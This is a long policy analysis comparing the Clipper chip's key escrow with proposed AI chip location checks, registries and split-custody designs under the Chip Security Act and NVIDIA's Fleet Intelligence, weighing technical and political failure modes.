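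Information about an AI chip is currently split among different companies. The designer knows its serial number, the distributor knows who ordered it, the data centre operator knows which rack it is in, and a cloud company knows who is renting it. Nobody planned this as a safeguard, but it means that a thief or an official has to go to several places to learn everything about one chip. The systems described here would combine this information in different ways.

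| System | Information | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Identity, condition, activity and estimated location of enrolled chips | NVIDIA, in its own cloud; each server operator can see its own chips |
| NVIDIA's reported vetting of neoclouds | Names of the neoclouds' customers and how much capacity they need | NVIDIA |
| Attestation under the Chip Security Act | A company's inventory of its chips abroad | The company, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable |
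| Location checks under the act | When each chip replied and how long it took | Whoever runs the trusted servers, which the amendment does not specify |
| Commerce's record under the act | Location and current end user of each covered chip | The Commerce Department |
| Registry for checking international agreements, proposed in 2025 | Each chip and its current owner | A central regulator |

Attestation exposes the least data, because the data centre's operator keeps its own inventory and tells the government only that everything is in order. It also depends most on the operator's honesty, which is why the amendment offers it chiefly to companies that American courts can reach. Location checks depend less on honesty but create a new collection of data, so it matters who runs the servers. If NVIDIA ran them, it would be monitoring its own customers on the government's behalf. An independent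 body would have no sales to protect, but it would be one more organisation that knows where the world's AI chips are.

NVIDIA and Commerce would each hold readable data that they could consult without anyone else's permission, whereas Clipper at least required two agencies to take part. NVIDIA's portal has to read the data to display it, and the amendment would let Commerce consult its record at any time.

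The amendment contains the start of a more restrained design. Its final rule may require companies to notify BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after they have had a reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. Under such a rule, BIS would be notified only of failures, so data on chips that passed their checks could stay out of its files.

Split custody would suit that arrangement fairly well. The registry could encrypt the identity of each chip's end user under a key split among three custodians, any two of whom could decrypt it together. A computer would process the daily check results by serial number, without access to names. When a chip failed a check and its owner had no good explanation, two custodians would decrypt that one entry. If 100 of 100,000 chips failed each day and the owners explained 95 of the failures, the custodians would decrypt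 five entries a day.

Under such a scheme, BIS investigators could not browse the registry for suspicious patterns, such as one buyer using a dozen company names in three countries, unless the custodians agreed to compute the answer for them. The amendment lists finding smuggling intermediaries as one purpose of later improvements, so officials would have a reason to prefer a full, readable record. The June text authorizes Commerce to build either system.

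## Which technical failures would return with chip telemetry and registries

Someone has to keep checking a chip registry for missing replies, because a missing reply is the main sign that a chip has been smuggled. Clipper's escrow agents, by contrast, could have left their keys in a safe for years. This is the biggest technical difference between the two systems, and it limits how much any form of escrow can hide.

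### What someone must read every day

IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central registry, but the daily check needs only a small part of what a registry would contain. The server needs each chip's number, the public key that verifies the chip's signature, and the longest reply time consistent with the chip being in the right place. It does not need the owner's or end user's name, or any record of what the chip is doing. A registry could keep the data needed for the check readable and encrypt the rest under a key split among custodians.

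The checking list would still reveal information without the custodians' involvement. Whoever runs the server can see the internet address each chip replies from and roughly how far away it is, and can count the chips at each site. Clipper had a similar gap, since police could read chip numbers without the escrow agents. But police had to tap a line first, while the checking server would collect its information on every chip every day.

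The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks differ fundamentally from Clipper's decryption backdoor. On the separate worry about government surveillance, it points out that companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would keep most readings out of government files. But the June text of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep its own record, and hackers can break into a company's database too.

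### What a thief would get

A readable registry would be more useful to a thief than Clipper's keys, which could decrypt nothing without recorded calls. It would also be small. At 200 bytes an entry, a registry of 100,000 chips would take up 20 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs.

| What the thief copies | What it reveals | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper unit keys, both halves | Nothing yet | The family key and recordings of calls |
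| Readable chip registry | Every chip's location, owner and user | Nothing |
| Checking list and server logs | Number of chips at each site and roughly where they are | A way to match sites with owners |
| Encrypted ownership records | Number of entries | Help or key shares from enough custodians |

A foreign government could learn from this data how much computing power a company has and where, and a smuggler could learn which failed checks investigators had followed up, though none of it is as intimate as a telephone call. The hackers who stole American wiretap requests in 2024 got similar information about the police. The damage would also be hard to repair. The owner of a Clipper telephone could have replaced a compromised chip, but a company could not easily move a data centre after someone stole a record of its location.

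*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that monitoring must not leak chip owners' sensitive intellectual property. Power and utilisation readings might show a competitor when a developer had begun a large training run. Leaving activity data out of the registry would avoid much of this risk, and a location check does not need such data.

A readable registry would therefore bring back the concentrated target, and attackers could exploit it more easily than a store of keys. Splitting custody of the registry would make it considerably less dangerous but would not protect the checking list.

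### Entries that were false from the start

Blaze could defeat Clipper's 16-bit checksum by trying random LEAFs until one passed. The same attack would not work against a location check, because nobody can realistically guess a chip's digital signature. Inspectors can also test a registry entry by examining the chip in person, whereas the police could test a LEAF only by trying to decrypt a call. If 5% of a large site's entries are false and an inspector checks 60 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%.

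A valid signature does not prove that the key is still inside the right chip. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, so that a decoy could answer after the chip had moved.

They propose identifying chips by a fingerprint, the small differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their test program makes a chip's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. Before sale, someone would run the program on each chip with many random starting numbers, called seeds, and record the results. A trusted server would later send the chip one of those seeds and compare its answer with the record. Each check would use a new seed, so an owner could not pass by replaying an old answer.

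Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips, running it ten times with each of two seeds. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs.

The test was small, so its perfect score is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, a server checking 100,000 chips a day would make up to 1,500 errors daily. Tee and Happel also do not yet know whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, travel or change temperature.

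Timing is another difficulty, because the program takes about 2.9 seconds while a location check depends on milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through optical fibre and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk and suggest developing many different test programs, so that an owner could not prepare for all of them.

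Fingerprints would also create a new secret to protect, because someone who stole a list of seeds and fingerprints could program a decoy with the right answers. A leaked list of public keys would be harmless, since nobody can sign with a public key. In 2011 intruders stole the seed keys for login devices made by the security company RSA, a theft that Abelson and colleagues considered far more serious than North Korea's attack on Sony. To limit the damage, several custodians could each keep fingerprints for a different set of seeds, so that a thief who broke into one could not answer the others' checks.

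A method in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, another 2026 paper, uses small rounding differences to identify the class of GPU that did a calculation. It could reveal that an answer came from the wrong model of chip, but it could not distinguish between two chips of the same model.

No signature or fingerprint shows who is using a chip. A shell company can register a genuine chip at its true address and name a false customer. Officials generated Clipper's keys themselves, but a registry must get ownership information from people who may want to hide the truth. False deposits of ownership and use data would therefore return. The problem is smaller for location data, provided that someone carries out inspections.

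### Opening one month instead of everything

A Clipper unit key could decrypt every call its chip ever encrypted. *A key escrow system with warrant bounds*, a 1995 conference paper, proposed narrower access, in which a warrant could cover any chosen period and specify one or both parties to a communication.

Limits like these are easier to apply to stored records. Suppose each site gets a new key every month, and write $K_{s,t}$ for the key of site $s$ in month $t$. The registry stores each record $r$ from that site and month alongside an encrypted copy of the key:

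$$E_{K_{s,t}}(r), \qquad E_{\text{custodians}}(K_{s,t}).$$

An investigator looking into one site's activity in March asks the custodians to decrypt that site's March key. The key will not open the site's February records or any other site's records.

If 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 sites and each chip is read once a day, five years produce 182.5 million readings. A key that covers one site for a 30-day month opens 30,000 of them, or about one in 6,000.

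Clipper's designers preferred broad keys because each wiretap covered so many live calls, but stored records can wait while custodians consider a request.

Keys with a narrow scope restrict investigators more than thieves, because someone who compromised enough custodians could decrypt all 6,000 monthly keys. Replacing the custodians' joint key each year would reduce the number of records exposed by a later theft, as long as the custodians destroyed the old keys once nobody needed them.

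A well-designed registry could therefore avoid this failure. The Chip Security Act does not require such a design, though, and if Commerce kept an ordinary readable database, a single login might give access to all of it.

### Two hours or several days

Limited evidence suggests that export investigators could often wait days for answers, whereas Clipper's target was two hours. For reports of failed checks, Huizenga's amendment mentions only a "reasonable time". Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement broadly aims to disrupt large smuggling rings and so reduce future diversion.

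These rings can operate for months. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report on a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The deal lasted six months, so an average of about 44 chips went through each day. If custodians had taken three days to release a record that exposed it, about 130 more chips would have gone through, or less than 2% of the total.

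Custodians are also unlikely to be the slowest part of an investigation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and suggests using timing checks to find anomalies, then following up with video or on-site inspections. Sending an inspector abroad will usually take longer than having two custodians read a request.

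Cases involving chips in transit are more urgent. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put location trackers in shipments they considered likely to go to China. Officers following a lorry towards a border may need an answer within minutes. Timing checks would help little, because a chip in a crate has no power and so cannot reply. If customs officers have already stopped the crate, they can hold it while the custodians look up the owner.

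The demand for fast access, which Abelson and colleagues thought would make split keys impractical, is much weaker in most export cases. Custodians who have a day to answer can keep their key shares on computers with no internet connection and have a person read every request. An international agreement on AI training might bring that demand back, because a regulator who feared that missing chips were being used to train a dangerous model would not want to wait three days.

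### A few companies and millions of chips

According to the 2015 report, hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build exceptional access into their products. For AI chips, a handful of designers could supply most of the software. BIS would probably make most of the requests under American export rules, so custodians would not have to recognise officers from more than 17,000 police agencies.

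Fewer developers should make fewer separate mistakes, but one mistake could affect far more of the system. A flaw in NVIDIA's program could affect every server that runs it, whereas a flaw in one messaging app exposes that app's users.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location does not show who is using it. Its claim that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale" is weaker, at least for cooperative customers, because NVIDIA monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

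Keeping the records accurate may be harder than writing the software. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how hard it is to account for millions of individual chips at every stage of the supply chain. Companies once did this by having employees watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination.

Suppose a registry covers a million chips, and 5% of them change owner or site each year. If people fail to report 1% of those 50,000 changes, 500 entries a year would become wrong without any smuggling. Investigators would have to distinguish these errors from deliberate lies.

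Large government databases can also fail for ordinary reasons. Abelson and colleagues describe an electronic case-file system that the FBI abandoned after five years and $170 million. The software problem is smaller for chips than for phones and messaging apps, but a registry adds the problem of keeping track of who owns each chip. Clipper did not have this problem because its escrow agents could find a key by chip number without knowing who owned the telephone.

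### Records that outlast their encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but were not an immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms.

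A record encrypted with one of these algorithms in 2020 was vulnerable from the start, even though nobody had announced the weakness. Re-encrypting the record today would not protect a copy stolen then.

Splitting the key may not prevent this either. In the threshold decryption method that uses a public key $A = g^{s}$, each custodian holds a share of the private key $s$, and anyone can see $A$. Someone who could calculate $s$ from $A$ could decrypt every record without any custodian's help.

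The security of Shamir's threshold sharing does not depend on a calculation being hard, because too few shares reveal nothing about the secret. But using the key normally means reassembling it, which again exposes the whole key on one machine. Custodians would have to accept that exposure, accept the risk that a quantum computer could break a conventional threshold method, or adopt a threshold method based on post-quantum cryptography.

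The chips' signatures could become unsafe too. If someone broke the signature method, a decoy could forge replies without a key extracted from the chip. A chip whose signing method is built into the hardware might be impossible to update.

A new registry could at least start with post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to it in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The Chip Security Act's final rules would not be due until a year after the act became law, so Commerce could require post-quantum encryption from the registry's first entry.

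Deleting records gives further protection. Abelson and colleagues noted in 2015 that many companies deleted e-mail after 90 days. If a registry deleted records of successful checks after 90 days instead of five years, an intruder would find about 5% as many. The registry would have to keep failed checks and ownership histories longer, because investigators might need them to trace a chip through several sales.

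Long storage would again be a problem, but each old record would usually do less harm than an old telephone call. A private conversation can remain embarrassing for decades, whereas the location of an obsolete chip may not matter to anyone in ten years. Customer names fall somewhere in between.

### An illustration with 12 missed checks

In a hypothetical data centre in Malaysia, a trusted server checks each of 1,000 registered chips every day. On Tuesday, 988 reply in time and 12 do not.

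If one chip in a thousand normally failed to reply each day, and the failures were independent, the chance of 12 or more failing on the same day would be less than one in a billion. But a broken network switch could easily stop all 12 from replying at once. The operator could also be blocking the replies. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a 2026 paper on checking rented chips, acknowledges that timing checks have this weakness.

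The server tries again for three days. The operator says the chips are away for repair but cannot produce a repair order, and then refuses a video inspection. BIS asks three custodians to release the ownership records of the 12 chips. Any two can approve the request. Before doing so, each should see:

- the 12 chip numbers and signed logs of the missed checks;
- evidence that the other 988 chips replied, which makes a general network failure less likely;
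- BIS's questions to the operator and the answers;
- the legal authority for the request and the name of the officer making it.

The custodians do not need to see the owners' names at this stage. They would still have more evidence than Clipper's escrow agents, who had to release keys based on a certification. But if BIS ran the checking server, a dishonest official who was interested in certain chips' owners could ignore those chips' replies and report them as missing. At least one custodian should therefore contact the 12 chips from its own server before approving the request.

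A monthly key for the whole site would decrypt all 1,000 records, so each chip's ownership record needs its own key. Two custodians each perform part of the decryption for each of the 12 relevant records. BIS combines their 24 partial results to read those 12 records, while the other 988 stay encrypted.

The records might show that eight of the chips belong to an established cloud company and four to a firm with only a mailbox for an address. That would give BIS a good reason to investigate the firm, but it would not prove smuggling. Things could also go wrong at several points:

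| Stage | Possible failure | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A reseller names a false user or forgets to report a sale | Checking company filings and inspecting some chips |
| Daily check | An intruder copies the checking list | Keeping names and activity data out of it |
| Waiting period | Someone moves the chips to another country | A shorter deadline when many chips are missing |
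| Request | An official invents the missed checks | A custodian's own check |
| Release | One key opens all 1,000 records | A separate key for each chip's record |
| Investigation | Hackers steal the opened records from BIS | Deleting them when the case no longer needs them |
| Long storage | Someone breaks the encryption on a stolen copy | Post-quantum encryption and early deletion |

Decoys would defeat the arrangement at an earlier step. If a smuggler had left 12 devices that could reply in place of the missing chips, the server would have counted 1,000 good replies, and BIS would have had no reason to contact the custodians. An inspector would have had to open the servers to discover that the chips were missing.

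## Which political failures would return

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for Chinese customers. The regulator alleged that NVIDIA's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. It attributed the claim to American AI experts. NVIDIA strongly denied having built in a backdoor, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

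NVIDIA's post about the Clipper chip followed in August, in response to both the suspicion that its chips already had such functions and American proposals to require them. NVIDIA argued that controls that could disable a chip without its owner's consent would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and cited Clipper as evidence.

The post wrongly says researchers found flaws in Clipper that could let malicious parties tamper with the software. The flaw Blaze found let users evade police surveillance but did not help anyone attack others. The post's claim that Clipper created a central target for attackers is reasonable, but the best evidence for it comes from later wiretap systems, since no theft of Clipper's keys is known.

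### How far the comparison holds

Clipper is a good warning about some chip controls and a poor one about others:

| | Clipper | Hidden kill switch | Disclosed location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it gives an outsider | The contents of calls | The power to turn the chip off | The chip's approximate location |
| Where it is | Hardware | Hardware | Usually software |
| Does the owner know? | About the feature, but not each use | No | Yes |
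| Can the owner refuse? | Yes, by buying another telephone | No | Only if the law and the seller allow it |

A kill switch has the features that made Clipper dangerous, and a thief could do more damage with it. Clipper's keys would have let a thief listen to calls, while the command for a kill switch could be used to shut down a data centre. A location check reveals much less than Clipper's keys would have. But Clipper was voluntary, so a compulsory location check would leave buyers with less choice.

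Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject the comparison with Clipper. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that a location check needs only a software update, cannot read what a chip is processing, and would be run transparently by companies, whereas Clipper was a classified government programme. The point about processing is the strongest, because even a complete failure of the location system would not expose anyone's model or data. Companies can repair software more easily than hardware, but they can also more easily extend it to collect other data. Companies would stay in control only if the Commerce Department chose not to keep its own record.

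NVIDIA's post made an exception for optional software that the user controls, but the company's new Fleet Intelligence requirement for overseas neoclouds does not fit it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the wider compliance programme as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. NVIDIA can still consistently oppose secret or disabling hardware, but it can no longer easily argue that every check should be optional.

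Buyers also have some reason to doubt that a disclosed check is the only one, because Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some chip shipments. The trackers were not part of the chips, so they do not support the accusation about the H20. Officials also picked particular shipments, much as police pick particular telephones to tap. Improving the disclosed checks might reduce the need for hidden trackers, though not for chips in transit, which cannot respond to a check.

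### A custodian inside the Commerce Department

Both of Clipper's escrow agents belonged to the executive branch, and one, NIST, was part of the Commerce Department. But NIST did not conduct wiretaps, so the police still had to ask another agency for a key. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce could keep the record of chips, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would use that record to investigate smuggling. The same department could then decide to search the record, carry out the search and judge afterwards whether it had been justified.

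The lack of independence would return in a worse form. Commerce would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments about the tracking requirements, but none of them could stop Commerce from opening an entry. Making one of them a second custodian would protect against a dishonest employee at Commerce, but not against an order from the president, which both departments would have to follow.

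In 1996 the National Academies thought the best argument for government custody was that voters can replace a government that misuses its power. That argument is weaker for chip monitoring data because the record would cover only chips outside the United States, and many of their owners would be foreign companies whose staff and customers cannot vote in American elections.

Leaving the data with NVIDIA would separate it from the investigators, but many in Congress do not trust the company either. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security and asked why the government had let him.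 Senators who think this way will not want NVIDIA to be the only custodian of evidence about its own customers. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the sales it would have to report as suspicious.

Foreign customers may worry that NVIDIA is too close to Washington. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced a new national-security team of people who have worked in government, which will deal with the intelligence community. A week earlier the board had reinstated Huang as chief executive after hearing from senior American officials, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). A foreign company choosing a custodian would take these events into account, even though they are not evidence that NVIDIA gives customers' data to intelligence agencies.

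### Rules written after the mandate

Clipper's critics had to comment before they knew who would hold the keys, and never had a formal chance to comment on the escrow agents or their procedures. The Chip Security Act would improve on this by requiring the Commerce Department to study the options with help from the public, chip companies, academics and specialists in privacy and cybersecurity, and then publish proposed regulations. If the department used all the time allowed, companies would see the proposed rules 95 days before the final ones.

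The improvement covers the tracking requirements better than the government's own record. The amendment lists keeping that record among Commerce's enforcement powers, and does not expressly require Commerce to first publish rules on who may open an entry, for what reason, or how long it will be kept. A company might also struggle to sue Commerce for ignoring the comments, because the amendment applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on public comment and judicial review.

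This failure therefore does not have to return with location checks, but it could easily return with the record. Congress could prevent that by barring Commerce from collecting any entries until it has published the access rules and taken comments on them.

NVIDIA is moving ahead with Fleet Intelligence without waiting for the law. The announcement describes it as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, but sets no limit on what an auditor may copy or how long BIS may keep the copies.

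### Foreign buyers and foreign custodians

CSIS compares the bill directly with Clipper, saying that European and Asian companies responded to Clipper by advertising their own products as private and independent, while American companies lost sales and reputation. This account probably blames Clipper too much. Many foreign products already offered DES, and American export controls had separately kept strong American products out of foreign markets.

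Suspicion alone can still do harm. China summoned NVIDIA two months after the bill was introduced, before Congress had passed anything and before NVIDIA had announced its location service. The check did not yet exist, so a better design could not have prevented the accusation. But China was also trying to build up its own chip companies, so its objections are poor evidence of what a buyer in Malaysia or Germany would accept.

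On allied buyers, CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter. Their reasons included American control through embedded software, rising costs and a wish for more independence. A country that relies on a fighter in wartime has to worry that someone might disable it, so the comparison would fit a kill switch better than a location check, which cannot stop a chip from working.

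Some foreign buyers already accept American oversight. G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia agreed to security and reporting requirements that BIS monitors to get NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Clears Export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. In 1996, by contrast, the National Academies thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to buy escrowed equipment for secure communications. G42 and Humain probably accepted oversight because they badly wanted the chips and had no equally good alternative.

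A foreign or joint custodian might persuade more reluctant countries. Suppose the ownership records of chips in Malaysia are encrypted, and Commerce, a Malaysian regulator and a neutral body each hold a share of the key. The result depends on whose shares are needed to open an entry:

| Rule for opening an entry | Can Malaysia block it alone? | Can Commerce block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce and Malaysia must both agree | Yes | Yes |
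| Any two of the three must agree | No | No |
| Commerce and one of the other two must agree | No | Yes |

The first rule gives Malaysia the most protection, but a corrupt Malaysian official could use it to shield a smuggler. The second would let Malaysia and the neutral body open records about an American company without Washington's consent. American officials would probably prefer the third. The neutral body could settle any disagreement between Commerce and Malaysia under the second rule, but under the third it could do so only when Commerce wanted to open an entry and Malaysia refused. Under either rule, both governments would care a great deal about who appointed the neutral body.

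The amendment directs Commerce to be flexible where foreign data laws require "novel or flexible approaches", so Commerce could agree to store a country's records in that country or to share custody of them with its regulator.

Joint custody could considerably reduce this problem in friendly countries, though allies also disagree about access, as the dispute over Britain's order to Apple shows. It would do little in China. Chinese officials had blocked domestic technology companies from buying NVIDIA's hardware after security reviews, according to Parameter's *Nvidia (NVDA) Stock*. Splitting the key would not change the policy of a government that wants its companies to stop depending on American chips.

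### Smugglers, renters and rival chips

A criminal could avoid Clipper by buying another telephone, but a chip smuggler wants the chip itself and so has to disable the check, spoof it or find another way to use the hardware.

Renting chips remotely is the easiest of these. At the Senate hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Location checks cannot detect this, so Commerce introduced its November 2026 licence rule for overseas data centres.

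The people the scheme is meant to catch would again avoid it, mainly by renting chips. Location checks could still make smuggling chips harder, and a cloud company could cut off a developer who rents from it.

Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist writing for Tech Policy Press, objects that honest companies would bear the costs of tracking while smugglers hid behind shell companies and resellers. But the direct costs look small. CSIS estimates that the software work would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Divided among the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already covers, the network would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year. The smuggled chips that reached Russia through India were worth about $37,500 each, so even $125 a year is only about 0.3% of a chip's value.

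Cost is a much weaker objection to location checks than it was to Clipper. Running the escrow system for the FBI's first 9,000 Clipper telephones would have cost nearly $1,800 a year for each $1,000 device. For location checks, companies would have to pay for servers and for staff to handle audits and investigate missing replies, and the staff could cost more than the servers.

Buyers could also switch to chips without American tracking. CSIS expects European and Israeli suppliers to benefit if American chips come to seem politically risky. It also notes that Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify investing in Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. But chips are much harder to replace than encryption software, which anyone could copy almost for free. Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that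 made over 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023. If that is right, even China's biggest technology company could not easily produce all the chips it wanted at home.

The amendment would let Commerce respond if this changed. Commerce would have to assess each year how well foreign chips compete with American ones, and it could waive the tracking requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The 1996 encryption controls made no such allowance for foreign competition. But the conditions for a waiver are strict. Commerce would have to find that tracking was an undue burden on American competitiveness and inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with the foreign chips. Some customers might already have switched to foreign suppliers by the time Commerce could show all this.

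Substitution is therefore a smaller problem than it was for Clipper, at least while the best chips come from American designers. If Chinese or other foreign chips caught up, buyers who disliked tracking could avoid it by buying those instead, much as foreign companies avoided key escrow in the 1990s.

### From where a chip is to what it is doing

Because location data is limited, officials have a good reason to ask for more. Hoefer opposes location tracking, but wants Congress to monitor who acquires advanced chips and "how they are being used". CSIS also doubts that location reveals much about use, and wants cloud companies to verify and monitor high-risk AI work. Both proposals would address the rental problem better than the location checks that Hoefer and CSIS criticise, but they would also reveal more about the customer.

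Huizenga's amendment would allow the scope of monitoring to widen somewhat. Its first study covers ways to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, which already includes remote use. Within two years, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would have to consider stronger mechanisms, including any method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". It could later require the mechanisms it chose for exported chips.

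NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already collects activity data as well as location data, and the government could ask NVIDIA for it without anyone having to install anything new. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's assurance that location software could not monitor computing work is true of a program that only times replies, but not of Fleet Intelligence.

Clipper's critics feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. The FBI asked for compulsory escrow in 1997, but Congress never agreed. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence has moved faster from optional toward compulsory. *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (Wccftech, December 2025) described it as a service that customers could use, and NVIDIA announced the neocloud requirement less than a year later.

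The political failure most likely to return is probably that the system's purpose widens, because both the critics of location tracking and the people who enforce export controls have reasons to want data on how chips are used. Some widening may be justified. For example, a government trying to enforce an agreement on large training runs would need to know what big clusters were doing. But that would be a new power with different risks, and legislators should vote on it separately.

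Split custody could slow the change. A registry could store activity data under its own key, and its custodians could refuse requests outside a published list of purposes. But whoever appoints the custodians may also be able to rewrite the list, so not collecting activity data would be a more reliable safeguard. The amendment does not limit what Commerce may do with the record it creates.

### Easier exports as a reward

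Huizenga's amendment raises the possibility of looser export limits for chips with security mechanisms, much like what encryption companies were offered in the 1990s. Looser limits are not yet promised, since Commerce could recommend nothing.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a good case for the exchange. It argues that without a way to track chips, Washington must either block sales to countries where smuggling is likely or accept that some chips will reach China. Reliable checks could let honest buyers in those countries buy chips they would otherwise be refused. CSIS is more doubtful about a mandate, but also wants easier access for foreign companies that agree to verification.

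In this respect the chip proposal fits its purpose better than key recovery did, because the check the government wants in return would help detect the chip diversion it was worried about. Key recovery let the police read what a foreign buyer encrypted, but only if the buyer used the product as intended, and it did not stop the buyer from using American encryption for something harmful.

The reward for accepting location checks matters only while exports are restricted. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed its restriction on selling the H20 to China, and by December had also approved sales there of an older generation of more powerful chips. A country that expects the rules to loosen anyway has less reason to accept tracking. The incentive to adopt key recovery disappeared in the same way when the government dropped its conditions and then relaxed the export rules.

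That outcome looks less likely for chips in the near future, because Congress is pushing for tighter controls. In 1999 many of its members wanted looser controls on encryption. In December 2026 the leaders of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee were criticising NVIDIA for letting too many chips escape export controls. The incentive would return, but it would probably work better than it did in the 1990s.

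### Leaks and false accusations

The Attorney General's procedures for Clipper gave no rights to people whose calls the police had wrongly decrypted. Huizenga's amendment also creates no remedy for a company whose data Commerce wrongly releases. A company that broke the amendment's tracking rules, however, would be violating the Export Control Reform Act and could be punished. Existing law requires officials to keep much export information confidential, but that does not by itself compensate a company when information about its locations or customers leaks.

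A company could at least negotiate with NVIDIA over a leak from Fleet Intelligence, and a large customer might get compensation written into its contract, but a small neocloud that needs NVIDIA's chips has little bargaining power. A foreign company suing the American government would have an even harder time, especially because the amendment adopts the export-control law's exemption from the usual rules on judicial review.

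Errors could hurt companies as much as leaks could. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply does not prove diversion. An honest company with 500 spare chips in a storeroom could lose its next delivery while it tried to prove where they were. The amendment allows a reasonable time to investigate, but it does not let companies see or correct their entries in Commerce's record.

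Unless the bill changes, the lack of remedies would return almost unaltered. One fix is strict liability for the custodian, as in Britain's 1997 plan. If the law set compensation at $1,000 per chip, a custodian that lost the records of 100,000 chips would owe $100 million. A private custodian would then have good reason to spend money on security and to delete records it no longer needed. If Commerce were the custodian, liability would be a weaker incentive, because taxpayers would pay.

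Companies would also need to find out that someone had opened their records. The custodians could notify a company after 90 days, and a judge could extend the delay if the investigation continued. Investigators would probably ask for many extensions, since smuggling cases can last for months. But once a case had closed, the company could check whether BIS had a proper reason to look. Clipper's procedures gave telephone owners no way to make such a check.
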